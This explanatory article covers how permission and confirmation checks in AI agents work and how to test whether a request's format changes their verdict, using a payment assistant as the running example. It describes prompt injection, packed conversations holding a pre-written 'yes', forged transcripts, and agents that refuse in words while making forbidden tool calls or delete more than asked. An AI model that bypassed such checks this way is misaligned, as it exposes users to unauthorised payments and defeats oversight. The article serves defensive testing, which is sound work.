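# Permission and confirmation checks in AI agents: keeping them reliable whatever the format of a request

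## What permission and confirmation checks do in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a mailbox or a payment service. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent can send money to the wrong account before anyone notices the mistake. Developers therefore put checks between the model's choice of an action and the action itself. Some checks apply a permission rule, which is a standing rule that allows, denies or requires approval for a kind of action. Others require confirmation, which means a person must approve a particular action before it runs. A "gate" is any check that an action must pass before it runs, including these two kinds.

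The same payment order can arrive as a sentence, a numbered list, a block of code or a set of data fields. Its format should not affect whether the agent may pay, but with some checks it can, depending on what the check takes as input.

### From a message to a bank transfer

Suppose a small company uses a payment assistant. The developer has given it one tool, which makes a bank transfer and needs a payee, an account number and an amount. The developer has also written in its instructions that it must state the payee and amount and get a yes before any payment. An employee types that the plumber's bill has come, gives the account number, and asks the assistant to pay Harbour Plumbing £480.

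The message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and holds the permission logic. The harness combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool, and sends them to the model. The model outputs a text message with the name Harbour Plumbing, the amount £480 and a question about whether to go ahead. The employee types yes. The harness sends everything again with the yes at the end, and this time the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with particular arguments.

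No money has moved at that point. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on its Claude models. Claude's reply contains the tool's name, a set of named arguments, and a stop reason indicating that a tool should run next. The developer's code extracts the arguments, contacts the bank, and sends the outcome back to the model as a tool result, along with all the earlier messages. This repeats until the model stops for another reason, usually because it has a final answer.

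The natural place for a permission or confirmation check is between the tool call and the transfer, when the action is set out in a few named fields and the developer's code has not yet contacted the bank. The developer doesn't always control this step, though. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and they have usually already run by the time the developer's application receives the response. A developer who wants a check before such a tool runs needs the provider to supply one, or has to leave the tool switched off.

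### Message roles and the single stream of text

Each message in the conversation has a role, a label for where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines five roles: system for messages that OpenAI adds, developer for messages from the application's builder, user for the end user's input, assistant for the model's output, and tool for whatever a program returns. Other systems often have no developer role and put the builder's instructions under system.

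The application, not the model, sets each message's role. When instructions conflict, system instructions outrank developer instructions, which outrank user instructions. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text have no authority by default. So the employee can authorise the plumber's payment by typing yes, but the words "approved for payment" on an invoice that a tool fetched don't authorise it.

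According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), most current work ranks instructions in roughly this way, by role label, with fewer than five levels. Nobody knows yet whether models trained on so few levels could handle many more. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on its context. In its example, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool returns an email. In one case the email contains no instruction, but in another the rest of the conversation turns the same wording into an instruction to send the details out.

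A message's role also doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it. In OpenAI's scheme, the user role holds what end users type, but it is also "a catch-all" for other data meant for the model. In Anthropic's interface, tool results go inside a user message, in their own block. Developers can also send OpenAI's models "assistant" messages that no model wrote. A developer who needs to know whether a person typed "yes" therefore has to record it where the person types it.

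Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, explains how the software turns a list of labelled messages into a single sequence of tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. The sequence usually includes special marker tokens to show where a speaker's turn begins or ends. These markers are conventions whose meaning a model learns in training, and two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones. Even with these markers, current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its role label to identify who is speaking.

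A packed conversation is a single message that contains several turns of a dialogue. The harness keeps messages as separate records, so it stores a packed conversation as one message from one sender, but in the stream that reaches the model, the same text can resemble several messages from several senders.

### What each kind of gate reads

A developer can tell the model to follow a rule, have a second model review what happens, or write code in the harness that allows an action, denies it or asks a person to decide.

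Telling the model the rule, as in the payment assistant, takes the least work. The same model reads the whole input, including the employee's message in whatever layout it arrives, applies the rule, and decides whether to call the tool. This kind of gate can handle cases that nobody listed in advance. For example, OpenAI wants its models to ask before taking an action that could do harm when it is unclear where an instruction came from, as when a user pastes in a web article that ends with an order to forward private data. It would be hard to write a fixed rule for that. But if the model misjudges the case, nothing else stops the tool call from taking effect, and OpenAI conceded in the same document that its production models did not yet fully behave as it describes.

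When a model reviews an agent's actions or conversations, the developer chooses what that model reads. A guard model labels messages or whole conversations safe or unsafe, so it reads the user's wording and layout directly. An action classifier allows or blocks each proposed tool call and may read little else. The one described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' output. Text that a reviewing model never receives cannot directly affect its decision, whatever the layout, but the model still has to interpret the text it does receive.

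Code in the harness can do these checks using only the tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users and organisations write deny, ask and allow rules. The program checks them in that order and applies the first that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic stresses in its documentation that the program enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. In the company's toolkit for building other agents, the harness first runs any checking scripts the developer has added, then applies the rules, and can pass a call that is still undecided to a function in the developer's own application. Anthropic notes that the deny and ask rules still apply when a script returns "allow".

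For the payment assistant, the code could simply require a person's approval every time before the transfer tool runs. This rule depends on the tool's name and doesn't take the employee's message as input, so the message's format can't change whether approval is required.

The format of a request can still affect these checks. If a tool takes free text, a rule for it has to match text. Claude Code's rules for shell commands, for example, compare the command as the model wrote it, and Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual way of invoking a program and is not a security boundary around the program. A transfer tool with separate fields for payee and amount leaves much less room for format to matter. With an ask rule, format can also influence the person who approves the action. That person decides from an on-screen description, and if the model wrote the description, the wording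 of the original request may have shaped it.

None of these gates replaces a limit on what the agent can reach. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish between what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The operating system controls what the agent can touch by enforcing limits on files and network access, and these limits hold even if the agent has misread its situation. The payment assistant's equivalent might be a bank account that never contains more than the amount needed to pay a month's small bills.

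### A real confirmation interface

Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the French AI company's guide for developers, describes a ready-made ask rule. The developer lists the tools that need approval. When the model calls one of them, Mistral's service stops the conversation without running the tool and returns an entry with the call's identifier, the tool's name, its arguments and the status "pending". The application can show the name and arguments to a person and send back the identifier with "allow" or "deny". After "allow", the tool runs and the model continues with the result, while after "deny" the model has to answer without it. If several calls are pending, the application can send the decisions one at a time or all together, each with its own identifier.

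The pause also works for tools that run on Mistral's servers, such as its Gmail connector, where a check in the developer's own code might run only after the tool has acted. Mistral's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation* includes an example in which the same settings exclude a tool, so a developer could stop the agent from sending email but still let it search the mailbox with approval.

The decision has its own field, separate from the conversation text, so a sentence in a message cannot fill it. The identifier is created with the call, so nobody can refer to it in advance. Much of the protection depends on who sends the "allow", which Mistral leaves to "a user or your system". In its sample code, a person types "y" to approve the call, and any other answer counts as a denial. An application that searched the chat for something like a yes and then sent "allow" on its own would use the same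 interface but lose most of the protection.

### Where the trouble comes from

A confirmation check can fail without an attacker, simply because the user is in a hurry. Someone who pays thirty invoices a week soon knows the question by heart and answers before reading it, or puts everything into one message to avoid a second exchange. Anthropic calls the loss of attention that comes with constant prompts "approval fatigue". OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically.

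Other users want to get around the rule. OpenAI warns that users' goals "may not align with the developer's goals", and one example it gives is a customer who tells a car dealer's bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. In the payment case, who needs to confirm depends on why the company wrote the rule. If the company wanted to catch mistakes, it is enough for the employee to confirm knowingly. If it wanted to restrain the employee, someone else has to approve the request, because the employee's own confirmation provides very little protection.

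Another risk is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an unnoticed line on the plumber's invoice addressed to the assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's view that defenders may never eliminate the problem and should concentrate on limiting its impact. A check before the transfer is one way to limit it, because the check can still stop the payment after the injection has redirected the model, provided that the injected text has not also reached whatever the check relies on.

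The agent can also make mistakes on its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model in an agentic setting has to fill in details its instructions leave open while keeping side effects under control. The model can get those details wrong, as in two cases from Anthropic's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code project, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A payment assistant would make the same error if it guessed which of forty suppliers "the plumber" referred to.

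Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. It also lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own. When it introduced Claude Code's automatic reviewer, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tested every model for it. These causes lead to failures at different points. A hurried user may really approve an action, but without paying attention to it. A mistaken agent may put the wrong account number into the tool call, and a check that only confirms that somebody said yes will let that payment through.

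### A message that already contains the yes

Now suppose the payment assistant instead receives an itemised list with a payee, account number, amount, invoice reference and, as its last item, "I confirm". The developer's rule was to state the payee and the amount and get a yes. The message contains a payee, an amount and a yes, but the assistant has not asked anything yet.

If the rule exists only in the model's instructions, the outcome depends on how the model interprets the list. It may treat the list as a request and ask the usual question, or treat it as a finished exchange and call the transfer tool. The list could come from a conscientious employee who wants to save time or from one who wants to avoid the question. An outsider could also have written the last line, if it came from an invoice that the employee pasted in without reading. The text is identical in all these cases. A guard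 model would see the same text, and nothing about an ordinary supplier, an ordinary amount and a polite confirmation is obviously unsafe.

With an ask rule in the harness, the confirmation question appears whatever the list says. The model calls the tool, the call waits, and the employee sees Harbour Plumbing, the account number and £480, and clicks to approve. A conscientious employee is then approving the same payment a second time. Doing this thirty times a week is a real burden, so a company might prefer to let the yes in the list count. Whether it should count is a policy decision that depends on what the company wants a confirmation to prove, and somebody has to make that decision before any code can enforce it.

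## Measuring whether the format of a request changes the verdict

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives an agent the same exchange as a real dialogue and as a conversation packed into one message, then counts how often its confirmation step fails, for example when a payment assistant pays because the packed text already contains a "yes". The closest evidence concerns whether chat models refuse harmful requests, not whether permission or confirmation checks work before an agent uses a tool. *M2S* (2025) found that many chat models complied more often with packed versions of harmful dialogues than with the originals. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) reports that the increase was as large as 17.5 percentage points.

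Results from chat models are also mixed. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that multi-turn dialogues exposed more failures than single prompts written for the same harmful aims. The two comparisons differ because the single prompts in *MultiBreak* came from a separate generator and were not converted from the dialogues. Still, a developer has no good reason to assume that the packed version is always more dangerous.

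Some studies of agents come close to the missing experiment. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that operate a computer, includes a case in which a forged transcript is used in place of confirmation. The agent passes if it treats the transcript as untrusted and gets proper authorisation before any high-impact action. It fails if it relies on the transcript, even if a tool then breaks and no harm follows. The same criteria would be sensible for a payment assistant. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in single-turn and multi-turn agent tests, but the two tests come from different sources and the paper doesn't treat the comparison as controlled. In *ChatInject* (2025), which placed whole dialogues in content that agents read, the number of turns made little difference to how often the attack worked.

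The format of a request could still plausibly affect the verdict at the gate. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave misleading earlier turns to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and reversed 32.1% of the tool-use decisions it had got right with the true history. In the scenarios of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent's bare claim that the user had asked for something was enough to skip approval for a permitted change. An effect of format would also fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely more on style than on role labels. None of these findings shows how often a packed yes changes the verdict, so a developer who wants that rate has to measure it.

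### One action in several notations

The closest published test of a gate, *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), varies how the agent writes its action, not how the user writes the request. Coding agents do much of their work through one or two general tools that run whatever code or command the model supplies, so a bank transfer might reach the gate as named data fields, a line of Python or a shell command. *ToolRosetta* checked whether action classifiers, which it calls guards, give the same verdict on all three.

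The main test used 1,938 recorded steps from two test sets for agents, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. In AgentDojo the danger comes from instructions injected into content the agent has read, and in AgentHarm the user's own request is harmful. A program rewrote each proposed action in a different format, translated the result back, and kept the new version only if the tool and every argument matched the original exactly. The user's request, the history and the correct verdict stayed the same.

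The flip rate is the share of matched cases whose verdict changes when only the layout changes. A hosted model can give different answers to the same input, so the layout doesn't cause some of these flips. To account for this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also made trivial changes, such as adding spaces at the end of the action, and subtracted the flips that these placebo changes produced.

For the strongest general-purpose models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, no error rate changed by more than 3.4 percentage points. Four of five classifiers built specifically for agents blocked far more harmless actions when these arrived as shell commands, and their false-positive rates on AgentDojo rose by between 21 and 47 points. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless actions to 29%. It also blocked 6.6 points more of the harmful actions, so a test containing only harmful actions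 would have shown an improvement.

The "four of five" result overstates the evidence against specialised classifiers. Three of the four normally judge whole histories or plans, were run through adapters, and were already inaccurate on the original notation. The other two classifiers were designed to judge single steps. TS-Guard's verdicts changed a lot, while those of StepGuard, a newer model from the same group, hardly changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five classifiers are too few to tell which property makes the difference. They also ran each classifier only once per condition and never executed a tool call.

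They fixed this with a forty-line parser that turns the Python or shell version back into the original fields before the classifier reads it. The parser removes the effect completely, but only because the rewritings were reversible. No such parser exists for arbitrary code or for an employee's free-form message.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

A model's reply does not always show what it did. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse a request in text while also making the forbidden tool call. It tested six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each field had four or five mock tools and seven scenarios in which the agent should not fetch the data requested. Five of these scenarios used a known manipulation technique, and the other two contained a direct request. Each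 field also had two scenarios in which the requested data was permitted.

Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the role and the tools. The safety-reinforced prompt also instructed the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The tool-encouraging prompt instructed it to call tools first and freely. With three repeats and a few other variations, this produced 17,420 usable runs.

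A program with fixed rules identified forbidden calls and counted each attempt, even if enforcement then blocked it. Another program searched the final reply for refusal phrases and private data. The table gives Cartagena and Teixeira's figures for the share of forbidden-data runs in which the model refused in its reply and revealed no private data there, but still attempted the forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
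|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 7% | 4% | 8% |

A low figure here isn't necessarily good, because a model that never refuses also scores zero. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times and attempted the forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share was 7.2%. The range was lower under the safety-reinforced prompt, from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek, but 219 runs across the six models still combined a refusal with a forbidden call.

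The model makes the call before its final reply, so in some of these runs it may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on. That distinction matters for patient records, but it would matter much less for a bank transfer, because the money has gone by the time the model refuses.

The overall rates can mislead, because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score if the tester counts only avoided harm. Under the neutral prompt, Claude attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tool at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek avoided forbidden calls in 21% of runs under the neutral prompt and 50% under the prompt that encouraged tool use, mostly because it called fewer tools under the second prompt, which nobody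 has explained.

*Mind the GAP* varied the developer's prompt and whether the request named a tool or only described a goal. It did not vary layout, and every request was a single turn. Naming the tool rather than describing the goal made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose rate of safe runs changed by 10 points. Blocking the tool calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. The data are from February 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

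### What a public competition found

People trying to get past a check use more than one layout. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario let the participant control one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. An attempt generally succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final reply.

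About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, 8,648 in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.82% for agents that call tools, 3.13% for agents that operate a screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts by technique. The three most successful categories were fabricated reasoning (4.3%), instructions to suspend safety checks (4.1%), and promises or threats (4.0%).

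Fabricated dialogue (invented user and assistant messages) was not among those three. It did better when the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, working about 30% of the time, compared with 27% for fabricated reasoning. The 30% can't be compared with the 4% figures, because the replay contained only attacks that had already worked at least once, mostly against weaker models. The organisers also assigned an average of four techniques to each attempt, so none of these rates isolates the effect of one technique. The invented dialogue was also in content the agent fetched, not in a user's message at a confirmation step.

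For someone judging a gate, the headline rates are too low because they exclude harmful actions when the agent's reply didn't meet the requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the reply requirements. A company that loses £480 has the same loss whether or not the agent's reply was candid about it. However, participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so in this respect the rates are too high.

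### Writing requests that match

A developer can run the missing experiment on their own agent. The first step is to list the forbidden calls in writing, because the measured failure rate depends on that list. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the same agent runs under several authorisation policies. The rate of unauthorised changes was 15.2% under the default policy, 13.3% when extra operations on items the agent was already allowed to change were permitted, and 7.6% when only changes visible to outsiders counted. A tester who picks the policy after seeing the results can therefore halve the reported rate without changing the agent. The models' ranking changed much less than the rate did.

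Matched requests must deserve the same verdict in every layout. A packed yes makes this harder because it arrives before the assistant has asked anything. It therefore changes both the layout and the fact that the rule depends on, which is whether the assistant has already asked.

It helps to separate two groups of requests, because mixing them would make a disagreement about policy look like an effect of format. The first group contains payments that the rules forbid whatever the employee says, such as a transfer above a fixed limit or to a payee who isn't on the approved list. If the verdict on one of these changes with the layout, the layout is the likely cause. The second group contains payments that would be fine after a real confirmation. For these, the right response to a packed conversation may be to stop and ask instead of allowing or blocking the payment, depending on the company's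 policy on what counts as confirmation.

The tester then needs a version of each request in every layout the gate might receive: an ordinary dialogue, a packed conversation, a paragraph, a list and a set of data fields. For the dialogue version, the tester should supply a fixed transcript of the earlier turns, as the competition's organisers did. Otherwise the model will write different turns each time, and the dialogue version will no longer match the others.

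Every version of the request should use the same payee, account number, amount and verb. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) separated harmful requests into a topic, a requested operation and a degree of detail, and neutralised each in turn. Neutralising the operation changed how often models went ahead with the tool by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. If the dialogue says "transfer" and the list says "sort out", a different verdict may be due to the verb rather than the format.

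If both versions of a request are data fields or simple code, a program can check that they match by translating one back into the other. Free text has to be read by a person or a model. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, used both a judge model and a numerical measure of text similarity to reject unsuitable rewordings. The judge made 115 of the 118 rejections, and the similarity measure made 3. One rejected version had the robot drop an object instead of placing it, yet scored 0.93 for similarity. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) had a judge model rate samples of 50 pairs on a five-point scale, and every reworded user query got a five. The rewordings may have been that good, but a lenient judge would produce the same result. A person should read some of the pairs, and adding a few pairs with deliberately changed meanings will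 show whether the judge notices the changes.

The rewordings should come from a source other than the tested model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) used a different model to reword requests to an agent whose gate tracked tasks by matching wording. The gate then reported outstanding steps as done or blocked, and the agent followed these reports, although it interpreted the same reworded requests correctly from the transcript alone. The test also included ambiguous requests that fitted two different steps, where the right response was to execute nothing. The agent booked a job on 31 of 111 of these without the gate, and on 32 with the gate enforcing its own record. The payment assistant's test set should likewise include a request to pay "the plumber" when two plumbers are on file.

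The test should include at least as many harmless requests as forbidden ones, in the same layouts. Only harmless requests can show the problem that *ToolRosetta* found, where the gate blocks legitimate work because of how someone wrote the request.

### Running the test

One wording per layout is too few, because wording alone may change how a model behaves. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave two models reworded prompts with the same meaning in a small pilot. Most of their behaviour stayed the same, but one model's attempts to probe its boundaries fell from about three turns per run to almost none. With two or three wordings in each layout, a tester can see whether a difference comes from the list format or from the wording of one sentence.

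One run per wording is also too few. To study whether an agent does the same thing twice, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks, or ten per model and task. In the competition's replay, many attacks that had beaten a model failed against the same model. Five or ten runs per version would give a usable estimate for most gates. The tester should decide in advance how to combine them into one verdict. A majority is reasonable for comparing layouts, but where a user can try again, even one allowed payment in ten runs is a failure.

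The test should also include a placebo, such as the same dialogue with an extra blank line. If the blank line changes 3% of verdicts, a 4% change for the packed version is little evidence that packing affects the verdict.

The tools should be dummies that record the calls they receive. For each run, the log should include the call the model attempted, the gate's decision, and the call that ran. Attempted calls show how far the developer could rely on the model alone, and executed calls show whether the whole system worked. One level of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agent payments in a simulated bank, tests the gate alone by instructing the model to call the transfer tool even though it has no permission to pay. Any transfer that runs is then the gate's failure, regardless of how well the model judges requests.

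Asking a model whether it would allow an action is no substitute for testing what it does as an agent. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of situations that differed in a single fact, such as whether a record authorised the action. When they asked GLM-4.7-Flash for a verdict, it blocked 0.6% of the safe actions and 59.4% of the unsafe ones. When they let it continue as an agent, with other actions available, it chose the unsafe action 98.3% of the time. All six models in the study responded less to the changed fact when acting than when judging, though the size of the gap varied widely.

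### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 forbidden payment requests, each written both as a dialogue and as a packed conversation, and the gate gives one verdict on each version. In this invented example, the gate blocks 192 of the dialogues and 176 of the packed conversations.

| | Blocked when packed | Allowed when packed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked as dialogue | 172 | 20 | 192 |
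| Allowed as dialogue | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The verdict changed for 24 of the 200 requests, a flip rate of 12%. The block rate fell by only 8 percentage points, from 96% to 88%, because 4 of the flips were from allowed to blocked. The number of forbidden payments allowed tripled, from 8 to 24.

Chance is a poor explanation for the fall in the block rate. McNemar's test, which is used for paired yes-or-no results, considers only the pairs whose verdict changed. If packing made no difference to how strict the gate is, each of the 24 flips would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a fair coin toss. Of the 16,777,216 possible sequences of 24 tosses, 12,951 have four heads or fewer. Doubling that count to include results equally lopsided in the other direction gives a probability of about 0.0015. The size of the fall is less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence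 interval of 3 to 13 percentage points.

If the 24 flips had split evenly, 12 in each direction, the block rate would be identical in both layouts and McNemar's test would find no difference, but the layout might still be changing 12% of the verdicts. *ToolRosetta* found a mild version of this in Llama 4 Maverick, whose verdicts flipped about 3 percentage points more often than under the placebo, with no net change in errors. The flip rate therefore needs to be reported alongside the block rate and compared with the flip rate under a placebo. If the extra blank line had flipped 5 of the 200 verdicts (2.5%), about 9.5 points of the 12% could be attributed to the packing.

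The coin-toss calculation assumes 200 separate requests. Running 20 requests ten times each also gives 200 results, but they contain much less information, because a request that fails once is likely to fail again. *SameFact* used the matched pair as the unit of analysis and counted repeated runs within it. It also checked its results by resampling whole families of pairs that came from the same template. A tester who produced 200 requests by changing the names in 20 templates should also resample by template.

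Testing many layouts also raises the chance that one looks bad by luck. *Mind the GAP* made 18 comparisons between prompts, so it applied a standard correction and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 18. With five layouts to compare against the dialogue, the threshold would be 0.01, and a p-value of 0.0015 would still be significant.

### What a perfect score leaves open

If the gate blocks every forbidden request in 300 independent trials, its failure rate may still be above zero. With a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 blocks in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, 300 trials without a failure can therefore only rule out failure rates above about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the 300 trials were 30 requests run ten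 times each, the limit could be close to 10%.

The calculation applies only to requests like those in the test. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what existing sets of safety tests leave out in *Who Tests the Testers?*. They had a model extract a specific rule about what the agent must or must not do from each unsafe case in a published set. They reduced these rules to a short list that still covered the cases, generated 500 new test cases for the same tools, and added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. They counted a new case as uncovered if the agent still behaved unsafely with all the rules in place.

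To generate the new cases, they had a model list plausible chains of tool calls and work out where each could go wrong. An agent might pick the wrong match from a search, reuse an outdated value, or skip checking that an action took effect. The model then wrote user requests around each chain, with varied roles and business settings. This usually found more cases that weren't already covered than asking a model for unsafe scenarios did.

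With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, one published rule set left 56.4% of the new email cases uncovered, while another left only 12.8% of the new finance cases uncovered. Stronger models had lower rates, with GPT-5 ranging from 6.6% to 13.4% across five settings. Rates rose as the researchers generated more cases, then levelled off, though the researchers don't claim to have found every uncovered case. The rules were in the prompt, where the agent could ignore them, so some cases counted as uncovered may be ones where the agent disobeyed a rule that did apply. A gate that enforced the rule in code might have stopped those.

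A test of format needs to cover different kinds of forbidden action as well as different layouts. Testing two hundred versions of an over-limit payment in five layouts doesn't show how the check handles a changed account number. *ToolRosetta* used one style of Python and one style of shell command, so its results may not hold for other styles. A grid with actions as rows and layouts as columns will show which combinations nobody has tried.

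Even a full grid contains only the cases its author thought of, whereas an attacker can respond to a refusal by trying something else. In the competition, none of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a tester who used them as a fixed test set would have given Opus a perfect score. But participants who could attack Opus directly and adjust their attempts got through in 13 of 37 scenarios.

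Successes also continued at a fairly steady rate as attempts accumulated, for the strongest models as well as the weakest. If attempts were independent, Opus's 0.5% rate would give an attacker about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and about a 92% chance in 500. Dziemian and colleagues add that adaptive attacks have beaten defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks.

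A fixed set is still the best way to tell whether an update to the model or the gate has made things worse, because the requests stay the same. To estimate how the gate would perform against a determined user or outsider, the developer needs testers who can see each result and adjust their next attempt, with as many tries as the real system allows. Whatever they find can be added to the fixed set.

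## Deciding which actions need approval and what counts as a yes

Before a tester can score a permission check, someone must decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval and which replies count as approval.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

Whether an action needs approval should depend on whether anyone can undo it, whom it affects, and whether its effects leave the user's environment. The agent can usually go ahead if a person can easily reverse the action and it touches only the user's records. It should ask first if the action is hard to reverse, spends money or reaches other people. Some actions should be off limits altogether, either because the agent's job never requires them or because the user has no authority to approve them.

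For the payment assistant, the result might look like this:

| Action | Reversible? | Affects | Leaves the company? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment without sending it | Yes | The employee | No | Allow |
| Move a duplicate invoice to the trash | Yes | The company | No | Allow |
| Add a bank account for an approved supplier | Yes, until a payment goes out | The company and the supplier | No | Ask |
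| Pay an approved supplier | Rarely | The company and the supplier | Yes | Ask |
| Pay someone who isn't on the approved list | Rarely | The company | Yes | Forbid |
| Permanently delete payment records | No | The company and its auditors | No | Forbid |

Adding a bank account moves no money and is easy to reverse, but it still needs approval because later payments will rely on it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorted agent tools slightly differently, by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world. Data sensitivity matters because a test of reversibility alone would allow an agent to read a bank statement without approval, since reading it changes nothing. The scheme has no separate label for reversibility, so the "delete something" category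 that Yan offered users covered both moving a promotional email to the trash and permanently deleting an old timesheet. A developer would do better to give those two actions separate rules. For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the approval question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards.

Developers can sort a few tools by hand, but may want a model to do it when an agent connects to hundreds of tools from outside suppliers. Yan tested this with Claude Sonnet 5, which labeled each tool after reading its name, description and list of arguments. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its main label agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, and its full set of labels agreed 69% of the time. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a whole category, the rule failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Referring uncertain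 cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools needlessly held up from 4% to 7%. The error rate on ordinary tools may be lower, because Yan chose many of these tools for being ambiguous or high-stakes. Even so, a person should check the labels of any tool that can spend, send or delete.

### Five conditions for a valid yes

Once an action needs approval, the next problem is recognising one. A yes is valid if it meets all of these conditions:

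- The person who gives it is entitled to authorise the action.
- That person has seen the facts that matter, such as the payee, the amount and any fees.
- It refers to this action and no other.
- Neither the action nor those facts have changed since.
- The person has not withdrawn it, and the agent has not already used it.

In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces a version of each condition for customer-service agents. It tracks what the user has authorised, what the airline's or shop's records show, and which conclusions depend on which facts. When a fact changes, the system cancels only the approvals that depended on it.

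Even a real customer can't approve everything. A customer who set a $100 price cap can raise it because the cap is their own, but they can't approve a refund that the airline's rules forbid.

Showing someone an action doesn't always show them its consequences. In one of the paper's examples, a customer uses a $500 non-refundable certificate to buy a $348 ticket and loses the remaining $152. The booking details list the certificate and the fare but not the loss, so the system calculates it and asks the customer to approve it. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that asked people to approve the booking but not such consequences. In that version, tasks with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 across three models given 50 airline tasks each. They ran each task only once, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

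An approval also shouldn't extend to similar actions. If two passengers travel on the same flight, approving one passenger's seat doesn't cover the other's. Likewise, if an employee approves one of two invoices from Harbour Plumbing, the payment assistant shouldn't treat the other as approved.

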